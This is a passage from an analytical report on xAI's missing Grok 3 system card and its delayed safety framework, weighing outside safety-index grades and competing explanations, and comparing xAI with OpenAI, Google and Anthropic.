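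Çelebi's sounder criticism was that the draft did not explain how xAI would identify and carry out measures to reduce risk. The draft listed three possible safeguards: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the internal activity behind a harmful answer. But xAI described these as examples that it "may potentially utilize" and did not say how it would choose among them, which the Seoul commitments ask companies to explain.

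He also mentioned a recent report that Grok would undress women in photographs when users asked. A finished framework would probably have done little about this existing problem, because xAI had written the document mainly for catastrophes. Neither of its two risk categories, as xAI described them, had much to do with sexual images.

Çelebi reported no comment from xAI, and the company appears never to have explained the delay publicly, though the Seoul commitments seem to require it to. In the introduction to the August framework, xAI wrote that it planned to "continuously review and adjust" the policy, but did not mention the missed deadline. If xAI had kept to its original plan, it would have had an updated framework about two months before it released Grok 4.

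## How outside trackers judged xAI, and what can be said in its defence

No government body checked xAI's promises in 2025. Most of what the public knew about them came from a handful of non-profits, which measure different things. The Midas Project, which drew attention to the missed May deadline, grades companies against what they promised in Seoul. METR records what each safety framework contains and gives no grades. SaferAI scores frameworks against how older industries, such as aviation, manage risk. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest, because its graders also consider testing, real-world harm and lobbying. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, writes longer critiques, including one of xAI's August 2025 framework.

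The Future of Life Institute wants AI development to slow down, so it is not a neutral judge of AI companies. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, which drew 30,000 signatures, according to TIME. The institute may well mark every company harshly, but it has no obvious reason to single out Musk's. He signed the letter in the same month that he founded xAI. He had also given the institute $10 million for safety research in 2015, though its largest gift came later, from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

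### Grades for the frameworks

The Midas Project launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker in February 2025, when the frameworks were due. It graded the sixteen original signatories on five components of the Seoul promise, mostly by reading their policies. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies got an F. The Midas Project faulted xAI and nine other signatories, but it also found that thresholds were vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so xAI's rivals had not set a high standard. The tracker's author described the grades as one person's opinionated reading and advised against taking them too seriously.

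In March 2025 METR listed twelve published frameworks and marked only xAI's as a draft. It checked each one for nine common elements. Five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all nine. xAI had five, the same as the South Korean internet company Naver, while Cohere and Nvidia had three each.

xAI's draft had thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards for released models, a schedule for testing and a plan for updates. It lacked conditions for halting a release or halting development, and a commitment to test models at their full ability. It also lacked what METR calls accountability, meaning plans for oversight from inside and outside the company. Only Nvidia shared that last gap.

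A count like this is rough. METR credited xAI with thresholds even though it had given only examples of possible ones. But xAI got no credit under halting conditions for saying it would shut down a system in an emergency.

SaferAI's method is much more detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. It checks, for example, whether a framework states what level a model's safeguards must reach if its measured risk reaches a given level. It gives a reason for each of the 780 scores so that a company or a critic can dispute any of them.

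The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practices of all its rivals would have scored only 51%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

These marks are low partly because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written, without checking whether the companies followed it. Their results suggest that xAI's framework was one of several weak ones, and that even the best of its rivals' frameworks gave outsiders little they could hold a company to.

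### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded xAI four times. Its staff gather evidence from public documents and a voluntary survey of the companies, covering several dozen indicators in six areas. They send the evidence to a panel of six to eight outside experts, mostly academics, who give letter grades in the areas they know. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages them.

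Panellists decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret. Four have served on every panel: the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, and the campaigner Sneha Revanur. "Existential safety" in the table means a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
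|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | D- | D | D | F |
| Score | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Rank | 5th of 6 | 4th of 7 | 4th of 8 | 7th of 9 |
| Risk assessment | F | F | D | D- |
| Current harms | D | D+ | F | F |
| Safety framework | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | F | C- | D | F |
| Information sharing | C | C+ | C | D |

xAI got its first grade about ten weeks before it launched Grok 3. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), only Meta had a lower overall score. But xAI's C for transparency was the joint highest of the six companies, level with Zhipu AI and well above Anthropic's D+.

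The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reviewed Grok 3 in its summer edition and gave xAI zero for risk assessment, which means every panellist who graded this area chose an F. Meta, which had at least listed some of its tests, got 1.0.

xAI nevertheless rose to fourth place, mainly for reasons unrelated to testing. Its six scores add up to 7.38, and 4.15 of that came from governance and information sharing. The panel gave xAI credit for making its system prompts public and for answering the survey, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not done. It also credited Musk's public support for SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

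The governance grade may have been slightly too high. The institute described xAI as a public-benefit corporation, but the company had given up that status more than a year earlier. Such mistakes are hard to avoid when graders depend on what companies disclose.

The panel was also fairly kind to xAI's draft framework, giving it 1.5, the same score as the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, neither of which was a draft. The panel thought that all the frameworks covered too few risks, and that no company had set out a clear, checkable trigger for a pause. Given these shared gaps, xAI's blank thresholds seem to have lowered its score less than one might expect.

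By the next edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), that winter, xAI had published its August framework and a model card for Grok 4. The index raised xAI's grade for risk assessment from F to D but left its framework grade unchanged, while Google DeepMind's framework grade rose to C+. The institute acknowledged that xAI now had numerical thresholds, but objected that the company had not explained what it would do if a model exceeded one.

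xAI kept fourth place that winter by a tiny margin. Its score of 1.17 was only 0.19 above that of Alibaba Cloud, in last place. The fall to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) therefore looks more dramatic than it was, because a small loss would have been enough to cost xAI several places. But its score also fell by 44%, to 0.65. Of the other companies graded both times, only DeepSeek lost more.

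The panel found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI, and one member saw "gaping holes" in the company's testing, which included no results on automated AI research. The panel called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a bad result to a release decision. It also criticised xAI over reports that Grok had produced sexual images of people, including minors, on a large scale. xAI had answered both of the 2025 surveys but did not answer this one, which left the panel with less evidence in the company's favour.

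The final score is lower than the one xAI received in December 2024, when it had neither a framework nor a model card. This suggests that publishing the missing documents did little to win over the experts who read them. The drop does not prove that xAI's practices were worse in 2026, because the institute had changed some of its indicators, adding one on safety incidents and another on military use, and panellists may expect more of companies as their models become more powerful.

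### The trackers' argument

The trackers' case against xAI is that it made a public promise, others relied on that promise, xAI did not keep it, and without the documents outsiders cannot check whether its models are safe.

xAI clearly promised to publish a framework and then to update it. The trackers' judgments do not depend on either promise having been legally binding.

It is less clear that anyone relied on the promise. None of the trackers cites a government that dropped a plan to regulate xAI because of what it signed in Seoul, which would be strong evidence. Jimmy Pham of The Midas Project argued more modestly that companies should not be "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they fail to keep. xAI did seek some of that benefit by mentioning its draft framework when it announced Grok 3.

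Whether xAI broke its word depends on how strictly one judges its incomplete draft and late update. A charitable reader could say that only companies that published nothing broke their word.

Outsiders could learn a good deal about Grok 3 by using it, as the early jailbreaks showed, but they could not find out what xAI had tested before release, what it had found or how it had decided the model was ready. They also could not test a version without safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done with some of their own models. The Summer 2025 panel praised both companies for this because such tests show what a model can do once someone gets past its refusals.

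With these adjustments, the argument supports only the conclusion that xAI asked the public to trust it on safety while withholding most of what people needed to judge whether they should. It does not establish that Grok 3 was dangerous. The Future of Life Institute concedes a similar limit in its own index, where poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

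### Was xAI's draft more exact than its rivals' policies?

One point in xAI's favour is that the draft relies on numerical benchmarks, which METR found unusual. Microsoft, by contrast, wrote that it used "qualitative capability thresholds" because they offer "important flexibility".

Most of the benchmarks xAI named were public. Once a model was available, a university laboratory could have run the same questions and compared the result with xAI's limit without the company's help. If xAI had followed through on its policy, the policy would have been one of the easiest in the industry to check, and this would have partly answered the complaint that outsiders cannot verify anything.

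xAI deserves credit for the approach, but not much for the draft itself. It had not adopted any of the numbers, so nobody could have caught it breaking them. Its rivals' policies were vaguer, but eight of the twelve companies on METR's list had written down conditions under which they would halt a release, which xAI had not. A loosely described limit that requires a company to stop is arguably a stronger promise than a precise example with no consequence attached.

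### Could xAI have tested Grok 3 without publishing the results?

Trackers can grade only what a company discloses, and xAI may have done more testing than it disclosed. It had a small team and was releasing models quickly, so it might have run the tests and not found time to write them up. There is some support for this from its next model, Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote on X in July 2025 that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI had not published any results at the time, and researchers at rival companies were criticising it for this.

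xAI has also made broader claims. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) described its AI as "built with rigorous safety and security at every stage of development". That is a statement of the company's mission and gives no information about Grok 3, which was by then more than a year old.

If Hendrycks was right about Grok 4, the lack of a system card is weak evidence, but still evidence, that a company did no tests. Hendrycks, Musk and the company seem to have made no similar statement about Grok 3, although one sentence would have been enough. xAI also published Grok 3's scores in mathematics, science and programming. A score on a biology benchmark is no harder to report than one on a mathematics competition, and it reveals no more about how the company built the model, so neither effort nor commercial secrecy is a good explanation for leaving it out.

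Unpublished tests would also have met only part of what xAI agreed to in Seoul. They could have helped xAI make a better decision about the launch, which is probably the most important purpose of testing. But users and businesses considering building on Grok 3 would have been no better informed.

However, publishing a card does not guarantee good testing. Anthropic got the highest grade for risk assessment in the summer of 2025, yet a panellist who had given it the best mark had "very low confidence" that companies were finding dangerous abilities in time. The panel noted that no company had commissioned an independent check of its safety evaluations. Readers of Anthropic's card could see which tests it had run and criticise them, but they still had to trust the results. The difference between xAI and its rivals is therefore real, but smaller than it might seem from looking only at who published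 a card.

### Do these documents matter?

A more radical defence comes from people who are very worried about advanced AI but doubt that safety frameworks help. They argue that no company's framework would make it stop development, and that tests on today's models reveal little about the far more powerful ones they fear. Some consider the documents harmful because a long, polished policy can lead the public to believe that a company has the risks under control. On this view, it would be better to judge xAI by the laws it supports and by how openly its leaders talk about catastrophe.

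Events since 2025 have strengthened the first part of this argument. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments while their models have become more powerful. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, in some cases by making the promise depend on what their competitors did. If companies can rewrite a framework when it becomes inconvenient, xAI's failure to finish one on time looks less important.

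xAI also did well for a time on the measures that these critics prefer. Musk supported SB 1047, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta lobbied against important safety laws. In the summer of 2025, this helped xAI to a higher governance score than any company except Anthropic. Musk has also talked about catastrophe more openly than most of his competitors. At the launch of Grok 4 he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that if it did not, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Few companies would choose that as a safety message, but nobody could accuse him of hiding the risk.

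The later evidence is less favourable. xAI sued to overturn AB 2013, a Californian law that requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. The company argues that the law takes its trade secrets and violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. LawAI, a research institute, describes the dispute as a conflict between the legitimate interests of a company in secrecy and of the public in knowing what it is consuming, and discusses the free-speech claim as a potentially broader challenge to disclosure rules. AB 2013 is not mainly a safety law, so the lawsuit does not contradict Musk's support for SB 1047. Still, it is hard to defend xAI as a company working for better rules when it has published little voluntarily and opposes compulsory disclosure in court.

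Lobbying is an awkward substitute for safety documents, because much of it happens in private and a chief executive's post in favour of a bill requires little of the company. Even a weak framework can show how a company thinks about specific dangers, such as whether it plans to test its safeguards against attack or only to train the model to refuse until its score looks acceptable.

The argument that frameworks are powerless also does not excuse xAI for promising one and failing to deliver it on time. Updating an eight-page document is a small task compared with restraining a profitable model, so the delay is a reason to doubt whether xAI would keep a harder promise.

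Frameworks have also gained some legal force since the trackers began grading them. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. Violations will be harder to prove when a company's commitments are vague.

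## Three explanations of the omissions

xAI appears never to have explained the missing system card or the late framework. Most people who have offered a reason blame either xAI's race with other American companies or xAI itself. DeepSeek-R1 is another candidate because of its timing.

A good explanation has to cover both omissions. A hurried launch in February could explain the missing system card, but it can't fully explain the missed deadline for the framework update, which was due in May, almost three months later.

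### The DeepSeek explanation

No prominent critic or former employee seems to have argued outright that DeepSeek caused xAI's omissions, but one can make a reasonable case for it from what happened.

R1's low cost directly challenged xAI's strategy of catching up by building an enormous data centre, and contributed to a sharp fall in Nvidia's share price. In *Go Grok Yourself*, Mowshowitz contrasted DeepSeek, which had gone "all-in on compute-efficient training", with xAI, which had gone all-in on scale. A quick, impressive launch was the best way for xAI to show investors that its chips were worth the money.

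Many people also compared Grok 3 with R1. Karpathy thought Grok 3 was slightly better, while Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast on AI, expected it to end up "in the R1 zone". Since R1 was free, xAI had reason to fear that Grok 3 would look less impressive with every week it waited. Safety tests take time, and a bad result can delay a launch further. DeepSeek had published no results on dangerous abilities and became very popular anyway, so xAI could have seen such tests as a disadvantage against its new competitor.

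Competition from DeepSeek is a better explanation for the missing system card than for the framework delay. xAI first promised the framework update on 10 February, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, so it already knew about the new competition when it chose the deadline. Competition could explain the delay only if the pressure kept growing through the spring or xAI had underestimated it.

### The rivalry explanation

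Mowshowitz read the launch as an attempt to take first place before OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and the full version of o3, its next reasoning model. He thought Musk "wanted very badly to claim the top spot on Arena" and to call Grok 3 the smartest model in the world while he still could. He cited the odd timing, since xAI's staff had worked through the weekend to release an unfinished model that few people could use at first. He added that OpenAI, Anthropic "or someone else" might have launched first if Musk had waited too long or if OpenAI had heard of the plan. He did not attribute the hurry to DeepSeek.

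If Mowshowitz was right about the secrecy, it might also help explain why xAI named no outside safety testers, since each additional tester could leak the plan. However, xAI let Karpathy and visitors to Chatbot Arena try the model early, so secrecy is at best part of the reason. Mowshowitz was also inferring Musk's motives from public events.

Hayden Field of The Verge took a similar view later in 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. In *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, she wrote that Musk seemed more focused on beating OpenAI and other rivals than on making sure xAI could control its system. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told her that "frenzied market competition" creates poor incentives for caution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also warned that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety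 guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

Gallagher argues that, across the industry, a company that pauses falls behind competitors that don't, so the pressure to weaken safety promises grows with the money at stake. She writes that this happens because companies write their own rules and then judge whether they have followed them, "not because the people involved are negligent."

Gallagher's best evidence comes from Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design its framework, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could force an expensive slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such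 policies once they became inconvenient. They argued that the investors behind billion-dollar training runs would not accept safety commitments that reduced their returns. They made this argument six months before DeepSeek released R1, so it does not depend on that release.

Musk has conceded something close to this. In April 2026, while suing OpenAI, he testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He was talking about profit, though, which is not quite the same as a race.

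Rivalry can explain the late framework more easily than DeepSeek can, because competition continued between launches. The weakness of this explanation is that xAI's competitors faced the same pressure, yet Gallagher discusses OpenAI and Google under the heading "Evading the rules" and xAI under "Ignoring the rules". Competition may explain why every company was tempted to take shortcuts, but not why xAI missed its deadline.

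### The company explanation

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argued in 2025 that xAI had "only a few safety staff" and so could not do safety research or introduce more than the simplest safeguards. He added that even with more people, the company would lack "the understanding or will". Lack of staff and lack of will are separate problems, and there is some evidence for each.

The best staffing figure comes from the Washington Post, where Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that xAI's safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025, while similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. They relied on two unnamed sources, and "most of 2025" may not include February. But if the figure is roughly right, xAI chose to keep the team small, since it had plenty of money to hire more people.

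Former employees disagree about who lacked the will. One told The Verge that Musk wanted the model "more unhinged because safety means censorship, in a sense, to him", a remark Tangermann repeats in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*. This fits xAI's marketing of Grok since 2023 as a chatbot that would answer questions most others reject.

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, blames his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Ba ignored this and refused to introduce safety measures. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on safety, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). In October 2026, Kim told the New York City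 Council that his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway, according to Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026).

These are allegations by Kim, who is seeking damages. It does seem clear, though, that Ba had a difficult combination of jobs. Nolan (2026) wrote in *X-odus* that Ba led both research and safety at xAI until he left in February 2026, so the person responsible for improving the models may also have decided how much time to spend testing them.

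Musk's court testimony is weak evidence that he didn't know what a system card was. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether he knew anything about the company's "safety card", he smiled and replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" He may not have known, but he was a hostile witness enjoying the exchange, the lawyer had used an informal name, and xAI calls its own documents model cards.

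Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported that Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek customarily publish system cards, while xAI had not. If companies under similar competitive pressure publish them and xAI does not, the reason probably lies within xAI. Barak works for a competitor, and he was generous to DeepSeek, given the gaps in its own reporting. Still, his inclusion of DeepSeek weakens the argument that competition from R1 made safety documents impractical.

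xAI's priorities could explain both omissions, perhaps too easily, because one can blame almost any failure on a lack of will. To avoid arguing in a circle, the case needs evidence about staffing and decisions that does not come from the omissions themselves. That makes the testimony of former employees valuable, despite its problems.

### Why weak enforcement does not settle the question

All three explanations depend on the fact that xAI was free to publish nothing. In mid-2025 neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had passed a law on frontier AI comparable to China's, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). xAI would probably have published a system card if it had faced a large enough fine or a regulator able to keep Grok 3 off the market, whether the reason it didn't was DeepSeek, OpenAI or its own lack of interest.

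But weak enforcement does not help to choose between them. The legal position was the same before and after R1, so it can't show whether R1 made a difference. Neither Anthropic nor xAI had to publish a system card, so something else must explain why Anthropic published one that February and xAI did not.

### What each explanation predicts

If an explanation is right, certain other things should also be true. The table sets out what one would expect on four points.

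| | DeepSeek explanation | Rivalry explanation | Company explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date | xAI set it or brought it forward after 20 January 2025 | xAI set it earlier, or timed it around launches by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic | The date matters little |
| Earlier Grok models | xAI documented their safety better than Grok 3's | Gaps from the start, because xAI was always catching up | Gaps from the start, even without a close race |
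| Rivals | They lapsed too, mainly in the months after R1 | They lapsed too, before and after R1, when competition was close | They mostly kept publishing |
| Later practice | It improved as the shock of R1 faded | It improved once every company had to publish | It improved under new leaders or outside pressure, and otherwise little |

The most direct way to test the DeepSeek explanation is to find out when xAI chose the launch date. If xAI had already settled on February before R1 came out, R1 did not cause the timing. The release could still have made xAI less willing to postpone the launch for more testing, but this is a weaker claim and much harder to check. If xAI's priorities were the problem, it would have left out the system card even with months to spare.

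Looking at xAI's earlier models can separate the DeepSeek explanation from the other two, but it is less useful for separating rivalry from xAI's own habits, since xAI was behind its competitors from the start. The oldest models are also somewhat weaker evidence. They were less capable, so there was less reason to test them for dangerous abilities, and xAI had made no promise about safety documents before May 2024.

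Comparing xAI with its rivals is a better test of whether competition or the company was to blame. A newcomer trying to prove itself may feel more pressure than the market leader, so the fairest comparison is with other companies that were also catching up, such as Meta. If they published fuller safety results than xAI in similar circumstances, it is difficult to blame competition alone.

If xAI's later practice improved, the reason matters as much as the improvement. In a framework last updated on 30 December 2025, xAI stated that the document complied with California's new law. All three explanations allow for a company to publish more when a law requires it, but they differ on how much more. A law that binds every large developer removes most of the competitive disadvantage of publishing, so if competition was the main obstacle, xAI's documents should have become roughly as good as its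 rivals'. If the obstacle was xAI's priorities, the company should have done only about as much as the law required.

### How the explanations can combine

Competition harms safety work more at a company with few people to do that work. Suppose testing a model and writing its system card would take one person 24 weeks. A team of three would need eight weeks, and a team of 24 would need one week in theory but perhaps two or three in practice. If a competitor's launch cuts the time available from ten weeks to four, only the large team can still finish the card before the release.

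In this example, the small team and the competition, whether from DeepSeek or OpenAI, are both causes, because the company would have published if it had had either a larger team or no competition. However, the company has far more control over how many people it hires than over its competitors.

Rivalry may also be one reason the team was small. A company trying to catch up has an incentive to hire people who make its models more capable and to leave safety for later. A former employee quoted by Tangermann described xAI as "stuck in the catch-up phase". Loose safeguards could also help xAI compete by attracting users who find other chatbots too cautious. In that case, Musk's dislike of restrictions and his wish to beat OpenAI would lead to the same decision, and it would be hard to say which mattered more.

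Haste excuses a short delay better than a long one. Three people starting on launch day would have finished the 24 person-weeks of work in mid-April, about when xAI began selling access to Grok 3 through its API. If they had moved on to the next model by then, xAI had chosen to prioritize that model over this work, even if competition influenced the choice.

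## Whether competition explains the omissions

Two kinds of evidence can help test how far competition explains xAI's omissions. One is the schedule for Grok 3, which can show whether xAI started to hurry after DeepSeek released R1. The other is the conduct of OpenAI and Google, which faced much the same competition and also released important models without a system card in the first half of 2025.

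### The schedule before R1

Musk was promising Grok 3 six months before R1 came out. In July 2024, he said that the model would arrive by the end of the year and that training had begun at xAI's new data centre in Memphis, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk promises "world's most powerful AI by every metric by December"* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Musk promises Grok 3 by the end of the year, and training begins in Memphis |
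| 2 September 2024 | Musk announces that the full data centre, Colossus, is running |
| 23 December 2024 | xAI says Grok 3 is "currently training" and gives no release date |
| 4 January 2025 | Musk says that pretraining is complete |
| 7 January 2025 | Musk reportedly expects a release in three to four weeks |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 13 February 2025 | Musk expects a release in "about a week or two" |
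| 17 February 2025 | xAI launches Grok 3 |

Training could begin in July because xAI used parts of Colossus before the rest was ready. In a funding announcement that December, xAI (2024) wrote that it had the whole data centre running in 122 days and had started work on the first machines 19 days after they arrived.

xAI was clearly in a hurry long before R1. According to The Decoder, Musk stopped relying on chips rented from Oracle because he thought xAI needed "our own hands on the wheel" to outpace other AI companies. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, reported alarm in Memphis at how quickly city officials had agreed to the project. He also quoted Musk's view that any task "can be sped up".

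xAI missed the December date, which was not unusual for the company. Grok 2 had slipped from May to August 2024. In the December announcement, xAI said it would spend its new $6 billion on infrastructure, products and research. It did not mention safety testing, though a fundraising notice is not where one would expect much detail about that.

Musk announced the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, on 4 January, according to ThePrint's *Scary smart… Grok 3 outperforms all AI systems* (2025). "Grok 3 is coming soon," he wrote in the post, quoted in Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. Developers usually do much of their safety testing after pretraining, when they also teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

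The forecast of 7 January is less certain. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Coming in 3-4 Weeks, Grok 4 Later This Year* (2025) took it from an X account that follows xAI. The account said Musk expected a release in late January or early February, which does fit his own post from three days earlier.

### Did R1 bring the launch forward?

Neither xAI nor Musk appears to have said publicly that they did any step earlier because of R1. By 20 January, xAI had built the data centre and finished pretraining, and it apparently hoped to release the model within about two weeks. It launched Grok 3 on 17 February, 13 days after the latest date in the January forecast. If R1 had caused a rush, one would expect the launch to come earlier than planned.

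xAI may have revised its plans in the days after R1, but the evidence is thin. On 25 January LatestLY's *Grok 3 Launch* (2025) again gave three to four weeks. Counted from that day, this means 15 to 22 February, which turned out to be right. But the site described the estimate as one that Musk had "already" confirmed, so it was probably repeating the old one. It also reported that on 21 January Musk was testing a compressed version of Grok 3, which would be cheaper to run. That was the day after R1 came out, but it is also an ordinary step for a company about to offer a model to millions of people.

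A supporter of the DeepSeek explanation could reply that Grok 3 would have launched even later without R1. This is possible, given Musk's record of missing target dates, and public statements can't rule it out. But nobody had announced a further delay, so only xAI's internal plans could show that R1 prevented one.

The last stage before launch did go faster than Musk had predicted. On Thursday 13 February he told a conference in Dubai that xAI was "in the final stages of polishing" the model and would probably release it in a week or two, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), which carried Bloomberg's report. He said he did not want to be "hasty" because "a lot of the final polish is necessary" (LatestLY, 2025). xAI launched Grok 3 four days later, without the voice mode and with the reasoning version unfinished.

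At the launch, Musk advised people who wanted a more polished version to wait about a week, until around 24 February. That date falls within the period he had given in Dubai. xAI may therefore have launched Grok 3 about a week before its own staff thought it was ready.

Rivalry with American companies explains this last-minute hurry better than DeepSeek does. R1 had been out for four weeks, so a few more days would have made little difference. Those days mattered much more against Anthropic, which released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, and OpenAI, which released GPT-4.5 on 27 February. If xAI had taken the full two weeks, Grok 3 would have come out on the same day as GPT-4.5. This fits Mowshowitz's view that Musk wanted to claim first place while he could. But Musk is so imprecise about dates that the difference between four days and a week may mean nothing.

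A rushed final week is also a poor explanation for the missing system card. xAI had 44 days between the end of pretraining and the launch. During that time it had a version of Grok 3 good enough to enter in Chatbot Arena, and it could have run the biology and hacking benchmarks from its draft framework on the same version.

### What Musk and xAI said about DeepSeek

Musk commented most directly on DeepSeek at a business conference in Germany at the end of January. TechNode (2025) reported that he praised the Chinese team but denied that its work was a "complete revolution in AI". He added, "xAI and others will soon be releasing models that are better than DeepSeek."

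That seems to be the closest Musk came to publicly linking Grok 3 with R1. It shows that he saw DeepSeek's model as one to beat, but he did not say that it had changed xAI's plans. He had a commercial reason to sound relaxed, since R1 had made expensive data centres like his look wasteful, and he may have been more worried in private.

In its launch announcement, xAI mentioned DeepSeek only in benchmark comparisons. For example, it listed DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, at 59.1% on graduate-level science questions, about 16 points below Grok 3.

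DeepSeek may have influenced one product decision. heise online reported that xAI would hide at least part of Grok 3's reasoning to prevent distillation, which means using a large model's output to train a smaller one. Critics accuse DeepSeek of distilling its American competitors' models. It is unclear how much of the reasoning xAI hid, because its announcement called the model's mind "completely open". Even if xAI feared copying, that would not be a reason to withhold the model's safety scores.

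In Dubai, Musk accused OpenAI of having become "closed for maximum profit AI" while he was assembling a $97.4 billion bid to buy it. On the same day he said that "now might be the last time that any AI is better than Grok", which Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, took to be about OpenAI and other rivals.

Benjamin De Kraker, the engineer who later asked how one employee could change Grok's system prompt without review, posted a personal ranking on X that placed Grok 3 below OpenAI's best models at coding. Buntz also reports that the post led to an argument with xAI managers and then to De Kraker's resignation. If that is accurate, xAI was very sensitive about how Grok 3 compared with OpenAI's models.

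These statements modestly support the rivalry explanation. Musk co-founded OpenAI, fell out with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and has sued the company more than once, so he would probably have attacked it that week whether or not OpenAI affected xAI's schedule.

### What OpenAI and Google published

xAI was not the only company to release a model without a system card that spring. Critics also complained about the three releases below from OpenAI and Google.

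| Model | Released in 2025 | System card | Company's reason for the delay or omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | Few people had access at first |
| xAI's Grok 3 | 17 February | None | None given |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | It was "not a frontier model" |

OpenAI at first offered deep research only to subscribers who paid $200 a month. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, which OpenAI wrote just before the Paris summit, promised a system card "before we expand access". OpenAI published the card 23 days after the launch, when it opened deep research to people on cheaper plans. This kept the promise, but the first customers had used the product for three weeks without a system card.

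Google's delay was almost the same length but harder to defend. The company called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most capable model and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought releasing it without a card broke both the Seoul commitments and a pledge Google had made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on its major new models.

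Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, said Google had not published a card because the release was experimental, according to *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. Google published a card a week after Fortune's article. It may have planned to do so anyway, but the timing suggests that press attention can get companies to publish safety information.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was only six pages long and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities would follow soon. Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to say it had broken its commitments. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, disagreed, calling the card "meager" and seeing in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Google later expanded the card, and the Future of Life Institute counted 17 pages that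 summer.

OpenAI took a different position on GPT-4.1. The model beat some of the company's existing ones, especially at programming, but a spokesperson said OpenAI would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). When CyberScoop asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed to a 2023 post in which it said it would concentrate its safety testing on models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". It also cited its safety framework, which covers only new releases that might plausibly reach a threshold the company's existing safeguards do not address.

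This is partly reasonable, because a second long report may add little if a model is no more dangerous than one the company has already tested. But a system card is where readers would normally find evidence that the new model is no more dangerous, and without one they have to trust the company's judgment. GPT-4.1 also reached a large audience. OpenAI first released it only to software developers, but in May gave it to paying ChatGPT subscribers and offered a smaller version to everyone.

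OpenAI still documented its strongest models. Two days after releasing GPT-4.1, it released o3 and o4-mini with a system card in which it reported that neither model had reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks, hacking or AI self-improvement.

Anthropic published a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the day it released the model.

### How xAI's case differs

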